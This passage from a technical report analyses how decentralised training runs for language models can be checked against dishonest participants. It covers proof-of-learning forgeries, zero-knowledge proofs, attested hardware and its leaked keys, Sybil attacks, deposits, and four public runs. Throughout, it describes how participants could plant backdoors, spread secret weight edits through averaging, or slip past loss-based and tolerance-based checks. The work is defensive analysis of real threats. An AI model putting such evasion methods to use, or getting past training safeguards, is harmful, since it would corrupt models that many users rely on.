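A dishonest trainer could also choose its roundings to its own advantage. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not plant a backdoor of its choice this way, because it can select only among models that differ in a few last digits. They leave a full analysis to future work.

### Whether this can work in a pipeline

Dolatabadi and colleagues write that "traditional checkpoint-based verification is ineffective" against attacks on pipelines, and cite Verde. They report no experiment to support this claim. Whether it is true depends on what the verifier checks and when.

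A verifier that looks only at saved weights can miss a false activation. If participant (2,3) sends one to stage 3 but applies every update correctly, its own checkpoints will be correct. The damage appears in the weights of other participants, who followed the rules given what they received. The record therefore has to include the messages between participants.

Verde needs at least one honest provider, which makes it poorly suited to checking a whole decentralised run. A client could give the same job to two groups of 32 participants, but a group counts as an honest provider only if all its members are honest. If 5 per cent of participants are dishonest, each group has a 19 per cent chance (0.95³²) of being entirely honest, and the chance that at least one of the two groups is honest is only 35 per cent. It would make more sense to assign each stage's work to two participants. The chance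 that both are dishonest would then be 0.25 per cent, although an owner with many machines could raise it.

Such a check would be fairly practical where a stage has replicas. To repeat one step of (2,3), a verifier needs its weights and running averages, which total 22.5 gigabytes and would take half an hour to send at 100 megabits per second. But if the replicas average gradients at every step, the other seven already have the same weights and running averages, so one of them would need only the messages that (2,3) received. For 32 sequences, these messages total 4.3 gigabytes. The hundredfold compression that Snewin describes would reduce them to 43 megabytes, which would take about three and a half seconds to send. Comparing hashes of the replicas' weights, suggested earlier for the final checkpoint, would also work after every update. If a participant edited its copy but published the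 hash of the unedited weights, recomputing its messages would expose the edit.

This design is an inference from the sizes involved, and no one seems to have built it. Arun and colleagues have made the arithmetic reproducible only on a single GPU, and leave pipelines and gradient averaging to future work. Srivastava and colleagues leave distributed training in general to future work. Replicas that average their weights only occasionally, as in Agora, differ between averages, so checking one another would take more work. In a pipeline like the one Ersoy and colleagues attacked, only one participant holds each stage, so the verifier would have to keep its own copy.

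Even a working version of checkpoint-based verification would detect false messages only after other stages had used them, so Dolatabadi and colleagues are right that SENTINEL can react sooner. But checkpoint-based verification would cover sign-flipped gradients and edited weights, which SENTINEL missed or was not designed to detect. The two methods would complement each other, so calling one of them ineffective is an overstatement.

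### Proof-of-learning

Before reproducible arithmetic was practical, researchers tried to tolerate the rounding differences. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that a trainer save the model's weights every k steps, along with a record of the data and settings. A verifier starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the next k steps and compares the result with the next saved set. It accepts those steps if the distance between the two sets is below a threshold δ. To save computation, the verifier repeats only the intervals with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, on the theory that a forger would need to make large changes.

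The main purpose was to establish who had trained a model. Someone who stole the final weights would have to invent a training history for them, which the designers argued would take as much work as real training.

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) soon described forgeries that needed less computation. One exploits the verifier's tolerance for small errors. For example, suppose a model has one weight that starts at 0 and ends at 10, and the verifier accepts errors below 0.1. The forger writes down a history in which the weight rises by slightly less than 0.1 in each segment, and supplies data that barely moves the weight. The verifier repeats each segment, gets a result within 0.1 of the recorded one and accepts it.

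In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), including several of the original designers, found that this attack worked only with a generous threshold. A verifier could stop it by checking shorter segments. They could not get another of the published attacks to work. But they devised forgeries that succeeded under a range of settings and took a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed. They also pointed out that a forger can decide which segments the verifier will check, because the verifier picks those with the largest changes.

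Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a much better understanding of how training behaves, including how far honest runs diverge. A later proposal tests whether a model has briefly memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on. It resists several of these attacks, but Srivastava and colleagues say it relies on an assumption about memorisation that may not always hold.

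Proof-of-learning would be a weak defence for a pipeline. It records weights and data but not the messages between stages, so it would miss a false activation. It would detect a large, sudden edit to a stage, but the effect of a gradual edit or a few swapped texts might fall within the tolerance. Exact arithmetic removes the tolerance, and random selection prevents the forger from influencing which steps are checked.

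### Cryptographic proofs

A participant could instead attach a mathematical proof that it performed a calculation correctly. The verifier checks the proof in much less time than the calculation took and doesn't need an honest second provider. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else, so the participant can keep its weights and data secret.

Producing the proof is the hard part. The participant has to write every multiplication, addition and rounding as an equation over whole numbers and show that all the equations hold. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the calculation itself.

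*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the published systems in October 2026. The largest network in its comparison for which anyone had proved actual training steps had 10.1 million weights, hundreds of times fewer than the 7.5 billion in the example. Kaizen, the system used for that network, takes 882 seconds to prove a single step, and the verifier needs 0.13 seconds to check the proof. Proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years. Srivastava and colleagues give a higher figure for Kaizen, 22 minutes for a step on 16 images, and report that their own method trained and audited the same step in 6 seconds.

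Another system, zkDL, appears to be much faster for a network of about the same size, but reports of its speed disagree. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) puts it at under a second per update, and *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) at tens of seconds. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026) still describes proofs of training as prototypes.

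Fine-tuning with adapters is more promising because most of the weights never change. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes proofs for the forward pass, the backward pass and the adapter update. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds to prove a step on 2,048 tokens with a small adapter, and 31.2 seconds with one twice as wide. At 16.8 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. That might be acceptable for fine-tuning on sensitive data, but a pre-training step can cover several hundred times as many tokens and changes all the weights.

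Liang and colleagues' own system handles far larger models, with an estimated proving time of 41 to 59 seconds for 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. These estimates add up separate timings for individual operations. A more important limitation is that the system covers only the finished model and does not prove that any training took place. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. This prevents the developer from swapping in a different model for the test. It would not reveal a backdoor unless the auditor happened to include the trigger, so it cannot replace a proof of each training step.

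If proofs of full training steps became practical, each participant in a pipeline could prove that its messages and its new weights followed from committed inputs. This would rule out both false messages and rewritten stages. A proof could also show that the first stage used the assigned text, but not that the text was safe to train on.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or change. In a process called attestation, the processor signs a statement of exactly which program is running, using a secret key built in by the manufacturer. In a decentralised run, the other participants could refuse messages from any machine without a valid statement. The owner could not then send false messages or edit weights, and the program could check the hash of the text.

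Attestation avoids repeating any work. Srivastava and colleagues give Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, as an example of hardware that supports it, and note that the GPU runs more slowly in its protected mode. Consumer graphics cards generally lack the feature, so a run that required it would exclude many volunteers.

Srivastava and colleagues warn that all guarantees disappear if an attacker extracts the secret key from even one GPU, because the attacker can then sign false statements about any program. Attacks on other processors have already extracted such keys. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack extracted attestation keys from Intel chips by exploiting a flaw in how they run instructions ahead of time. In 2025 TEE.fail read keys from newer server processors through a device attached to the memory, and showed that stolen keys could also undermine Nvidia's GPU attestation.

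Manufacturers can fix many flaws with updates, but physical attacks are a particular problem in decentralised runs. A participant who wants to cheat owns the machine and can work on it undisturbed for as long as necessary, whereas someone renting a machine in a data centre usually can't open it. Attestation therefore makes cheating harder for most participants, but a coordinator would be unwise to drop all other checks.

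### Cost, trust and coverage

The table compares the methods as they would apply to a pipeline. "Swapped text" means a participant trains on something other than the assigned text. None of the methods detects poison in the assigned text itself.

| Method | Extra cost | Who or what must be trusted | False message | Rewritten stage | Swapped text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated layers | about twice the computation and memory | the checking stage, both end stages, the central server | caught | caught if the checker updates its own copy | not covered |
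| Spot checks of 5% of steps | about 5% more computation, records of every step, reproducible arithmetic | the verifier | 5% chance per altered step | 5% chance per edit, 40% for ten | 5% chance per altered step |
| Two providers and a referee | at least twice the computation, further slowed by reproducible arithmetic | one of the two providers, and the referee | caught afterwards, if the record includes messages | caught | caught |
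| Proof-of-learning | storage of many checkpoints, repetition of some steps | the verifier and its error threshold | missed | gradual edits may pass | small effects may pass |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | at least 10,000 times the computation | the cryptography | caught | caught | caught if the proof covers the text's hash |
| Attested hardware | some slowdown, special processors | the manufacturer, and the secrecy of every key | prevented until a key leaks | prevented until a key leaks | prevented if the program checks the text's hash |

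## How public training runs limit each participant

Organisers of public runs use only some of the defences described so far. They also set simpler limits by deciding who may join, what each participant works on and which tasks stay on trusted machines. These limits varied across four runs from 2025 and 2026. The first is Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-weight model that Avraham and colleagues trained with Agora in May and June 2026. Lidin and colleagues reported on the second, Covenant-72B, in March 2026. Jaghouar and colleagues reported on the third, INTELLECT-2, which the company Prime Intellect organised, in May 2025. The fourth is Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model that Nous Research trained on its Psyche network. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes the design.

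| | Pluralis-8B | Covenant-72B | INTELLECT-2 | Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's work | forward and backward passes, local weight updates | 30 training steps per round | writing and scoring answers | training steps |
| Part of the model held | one middle stage | full copy | full copy | full copy |
| Who could join | anyone with a suitable consumer GPU or an L40S, up to 60 machines at once | anyone, with eight B200 GPUs expected | anyone with compatible hardware | approved participants |
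| Main check | software, hardware and identity on entry | effect of an update on the loss | repetition of some of the work | confirmation that results were shared |
| Who checked | Pluralis | a validator | trusted validators | participants acting as witnesses |
| What stayed central | first and last stages, averaging, admission | scoring, later fine-tuning | gradients, distribution of weights, task allocation | admission |
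| Cheating reported | none | no count | no count | none |

The last row is weak evidence that participants were honest. An organiser can report only the cheating it detects, and two of these runs had few ways to detect a false result.

### Checking work during the run

INTELLECT-2 had the most direct checks, partly because written answers are easier to check than gradients. As a participant's machine generated an answer, it recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's final activations every 32 tokens. A trusted validator then ran the finished text through the same model and compared the activations, allowing for rounding differences between GPUs. Because the validator had the full text, it could process all the tokens at once, up to 100 times faster than the participant generated them. Recording the fingerprints slowed participants by about 1 per cent.

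Matching activations do not prove that the right model wrote the text. A participant could save money by writing answers with a smaller model and then running them through the right one to get matching activations. The validators therefore also checked the probability that the right model assigned to each token, since a smaller model's text contains an unusual number of tokens to which the larger model assigns a very low probability. Another check rejected answers that stopped early. A formula based on the participant's address and the step number determined the problems, so nobody could pick easy ones.

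The scores had less protection. Participants' machines ran the programs that the model wrote and reported whether they passed the tests. Jaghouar and colleagues describe only one check on a reported reward, that it lies within a permitted range, and a false score of 1 for a wrong answer would pass it. Trusted machines could recompute the scores, which would take little computation for maths problems, but the paper does not mention this.

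In each round of Covenant-72B, participants trained for about 20 minutes and uploaded compressed updates to commercial cloud storage. A validator applied some of these updates to the model one at a time and measured how much each lowered the loss on a small amount of text. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. An update copied from another participant would probably lower the loss more on other text than on the copier's assigned text, and the validator would then give it a negative score.

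The validator combined these results with quicker checks on all participants and a ranking built up over many rounds, then chose up to 20 updates. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update and 16.9 updates went into the model. Lidin and colleagues mention failed checks, low quality and suspected copying as reasons for leaving updates out, but do not say how often each occurred. They also do not say who ran the validator.

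The system scaled the updates relative to their median length before averaging them, which is a good defence against the oversized updates described earlier. With 17 contributors, each then has about 6 per cent of the influence on the average. The loss test should catch most crude disruption.

The validator's loss check is less likely to catch poisoned text. Each participant in Covenant's run trained on about 11.8 million tokens per round. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment came to about 420,000 tokens, or 3.6 per cent of that. An update based mostly on the assigned text could still lower the loss on that text, and the validator would not know which trigger to test. Averaging and compression might weaken the backdoor too much for it to work, but nobody has published a test of this on Covenant's system.

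Psyche's checks were at an earlier stage. A program on the Solana blockchain, called the coordinator, randomly assigned text to participants and chose some of them as witnesses, who confirmed that the others had shared their results. Nous Research also planned to give two participants the same text and compare their compressed updates, but described practical verification as "still an open problem". Honest updates differ slightly, so the comparison must allow small differences to avoid flagging honest participants, and a dishonest participant can repeatedly make changes small enough to pass.

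Psyche can also send only the sign of each selected number. This reduces traffic and prevents participants from sending numbers that are far too large, though they can still send the wrong signs.

Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes the network as secured by the Solana blockchain's consensus. That consensus can protect the record of who took part and which text they received, but it cannot verify that a participant calculated an update correctly.

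In the Pluralis-8B run, the main check came before a machine joined. A service called the Authorizer tested the machine's hardware and connection, required an account and checked that it was running unmodified software. Admitted machines received signed credentials that expired after a short time, so Pluralis could exclude a machine by not renewing its credentials. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that once a machine had joined, Pluralis had no direct way to confirm that it was doing its work. A monitoring program checked that machines were in their assigned stages and that only authorised trainers reported the loss.

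Checking a machine's software when it joins helps against careless changes, but the owner still controls the machine afterwards. Agora also relied on participants' software to shut itself down after two failures in three rounds of averaging. This rule works for honest machines with bad connections, but a dishonest owner could remove it.

### One owner posing as many

Limits on each participant offer little protection against a Sybil attack, in which one owner joins under many names. In Covenant-72B, an owner with five of the 17 contributions would have 29 per cent of the influence. An owner with more than half of the submissions could also determine the median length used to scale everyone's updates.

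Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participant IDs, which they call a lower bound on the number of participants because an ID can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several IDs, so there may have been fewer than 70 participants.

Pluralis recorded accounts as well as machines, and credits 176 operators with the 330 contributor machines, so many operators openly ran more than one machine. The organiser can ban an account, but Avraham and colleagues do not describe a check that different accounts belong to different people.

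Requiring expensive hardware makes false identities more costly if participants must show that each identity has its own machine. Covenant's requirement of eight data-centre GPUs is a large obstacle for an ordinary volunteer but a much smaller one for a company or a government. Pluralis required a fast connection, 80 gigabytes of RAM and a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. Many more people, including dishonest ones, can afford that.

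The cap of 60 contributors also slowed anyone trying to fill the run with their own accounts. Clients made 3.3 million requests to join, and Pluralis rejected 99.98 per cent of the requests, mostly because the run was full. The clients that got in typically waited 5.8 hours. A queue is a weak defence, because one person with many accounts can wait in it many times. Nous Research's approval list deals with the problem more directly, but the organiser has to know whom it is approving, and the run is no longer open to everyone.

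### Trusted stages and assignment

Pluralis controlled a large part of the pipeline itself. It ran the first stage on 8 of its own machines and the last on 16, and kept 4 more in each of the five middle stages. With 60 contributors, it owned 44 of the 104 machines, or 42 per cent. The first and last stages supplied about 30 per cent of the computing power. The run's dashboard also listed Pluralis as the owner of all the trainers, which carried messages between stages.

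This arrangement ruled out several attacks. Contributors could not change the text or the correct next tokens. They could not falsify the averages that others received, because only Pluralis machines computed them. New contributors downloaded their weights from checkpoints saved by Pluralis machines, not from other contributors.

Pluralis also ran the first 5,000 of about 60,000 steps alone. For SENTINEL, Dolatabadi and colleagues recommend that training start with only honest participants and that every stage include a trusted machine. Several people worked on both projects, but Avraham and colleagues do not mention using SENTINEL in the public run.

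Contributors in the 8-billion-weight run still influenced their stage through the weights they submitted for averaging. Every 20 steps, the replicas averaged 5 per cent of their weights, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps, or about every five and a half hours. If one of 16 equally weighted replicas kept restoring a secret edit to its own copy, half of the edit would spread to the others after each weight had been averaged 11 times, or in about two and a half days, by the same calculation as for eight replicas earlier. Judging by the joining figures, an average stay lasted about three days, including roughly seven hours at the start when a newcomer's weights did not count. An ordinary stay could therefore be long enough to spread half of an edit.

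This is a calculation, not a result observed in the run. The spread could be faster, because each replica's influence depended on the number of sequences its own software reported processing. Avraham and colleagues describe no check on that number and no limit on how far a contributor's weights could differ from the rest. Pluralis could conveniently add both to its averaging machines, which already receive weights from every contributor.

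Contributors could not choose their stage. The Authorizer sent each newcomer to a stage that was short of machines, which kept the pipeline balanced. Random assignment would be harder to predict, but neither method prevents an owner with several machines from reaching a particular stage. If each machine has a 20 per cent chance of landing there, an owner with five machines has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one in.

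Moving participants between stages during training would interrupt an edit that needs several days to spread, but it would do little against somebody who only wants to disrupt the run, since they can do that from any stage. In Agora, a newcomer spends about seven hours catching up, so a daily move would take up 29 per cent of each contributor's time and a weekly move 4 per cent. Rotation would also expose more of the model to each participant. A contributor that had passed through all five middle stages would have held 20 of the 32 layers, which conflicts with Pluralis' aim that no participant should ever have the complete model.

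### Returning to a saved checkpoint

Pluralis saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, or about every seven hours. Nous Research divided its run into periods (of 500 steps, for example) and saved the model at the end of each. Newcomers joined at these breaks, and participants could leave without disturbing a step in progress.

If an attack on Pluralis-8B had begun just after a checkpoint and lasted 3,500 steps before anyone noticed, returning to that checkpoint would have discarded two days of training, or 6 per cent of the run. Keeping all 120 checkpoints would be affordable, since they would take up about 12 terabytes. Each would hold the model's 8.6 billion weights and their running averages, which take up about 100 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

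It is harder to tell which checkpoint is clean. A sudden rise in the loss shows when the damage began, but a backdoor added gradually may leave no such sign. If the organiser discovers the backdoor after the run has ended and cannot tell when it was introduced, the only safe checkpoint may be the last one saved before strangers joined. For Pluralis-8B, that would mean repeating about 92 per cent of the training. Records of who held which stage, and when, could narrow the search.

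### What deposits deter

A coordinator can require each participant to pay a deposit and keep the money if it catches the participant cheating. Suppose that a cheat gains 100 if nobody notices and has a 40 per cent chance of being caught. That is roughly the chance of catching at least one of ten altered steps when a verifier checks 5 per cent of them. With a deposit of D, the average result of cheating is

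0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × D

This is negative only if D is more than 150. In general, for a gain G and a chance p of being caught, the deposit has to exceed

G(1 − p)/p

If the chance of being caught falls to 5 per cent, the deposit has to exceed 1,900. A large deposit can therefore make up for infrequent checks, but it excludes honest people who cannot afford to lock up the money. It also makes false accusations more expensive. With a deposit of 150 and a 1 per cent chance of a wrongful penalty, honest participants lose 1.5 each time on average.

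Deposits work well against a participant who wants to do less work. The participant gains what they save on electricity and computing, which the coordinator can estimate. Joining under ten names does not help, because each name needs its own deposit and has the same chance of being caught. An expelled participant also has to pay a new deposit to return.

Somebody who plants a backdoor may gain far more outside the system. If a successful backdoor is worth a million to them, the deposit must exceed 1.5 million to deter them, at the same 40 per cent chance of being caught. The coordinator does not know this value and could not demand such a sum from volunteers. If the coordinator catches the attacker only after the model is in use, the attacker may keep the gain and lose just the deposit, which would then have to exceed the gain divided by 0.4, or 2.5 million. A government or a competitor might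 accept even that loss.

INTELLECT-2 came closest to this arrangement. A participant whose file failed a check was "slashed and evicted", so it lost money as well as its place. Jaghouar and colleagues do not say how much money was lost or how many participants lost it. Covenant-72B rewarded useful updates, so a cheat risked losing future income. Avraham and colleagues describe a public contribution score but no deposit, and Nous Research does not describe a deposit for Psyche either.

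### Testing the finished model

Ordinary evaluation can show whether a run produced a useful model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B answered 67.1 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. Pluralis used the same methods as in its public run to train a reference model on a reliable cluster for 27,000 steps. The public run's loss was only slightly higher. These comparisons are good evidence against serious disruption, but weak evidence about whether a model has a backdoor. Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor hardly changed the loss, and a standard test is unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger.

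Comparing weights with saved checkpoints could reveal a sudden edit. Avraham and colleagues measured how far Pluralis' own replicas differed every 500 steps, which gives some idea of normal variation. The differences rose sharply around steps 10,000, 40,000 and 50,000, when network problems interrupted the averaging, so harmless faults would sometimes trigger an alarm based on them. Such an alarm could also miss a gradual edit. Once averaging has spread the edit to every replica, the copies agree again, and the change from one checkpoint to the next combines the edit with everything the model has learned in between.

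The remaining option is to look for the backdoor without knowing its trigger, which requires guessing what the backdoor does. A tester who suspects that it switches off refusals, for example, could add each possible token to, say, five harmful requests that the model normally refuses. Pluralis-8B has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, so this takes about 640,000 answers, which is practical for a model of that size. If the trigger is a pair of tokens, the number rises to 82 billion. At 100 tokens per answer, generating them all would take about five times the computation used to train Pluralis-8B.

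CHORUS, by Biswas and colleagues, avoids this search, but it checks only for planted refusals and fixed sentences. They tested it on shared adapters, not on the finished model of a public run. None of the four organisers describes searching its finished model for backdoors.

Even a detector as accurate as CHORUS was on adapters could be wrong about most of the models it flagged. If one released model in a hundred had a backdoor, and the detector caught all of them but also flagged 4.7 per cent of clean models, fewer than one in five flagged models would have a backdoor. Saved checkpoints would help to settle these cases, because a tester could try the same suspicious prompts on earlier versions of the model, find out when the behaviour first appeared, and check who was taking part at the time.
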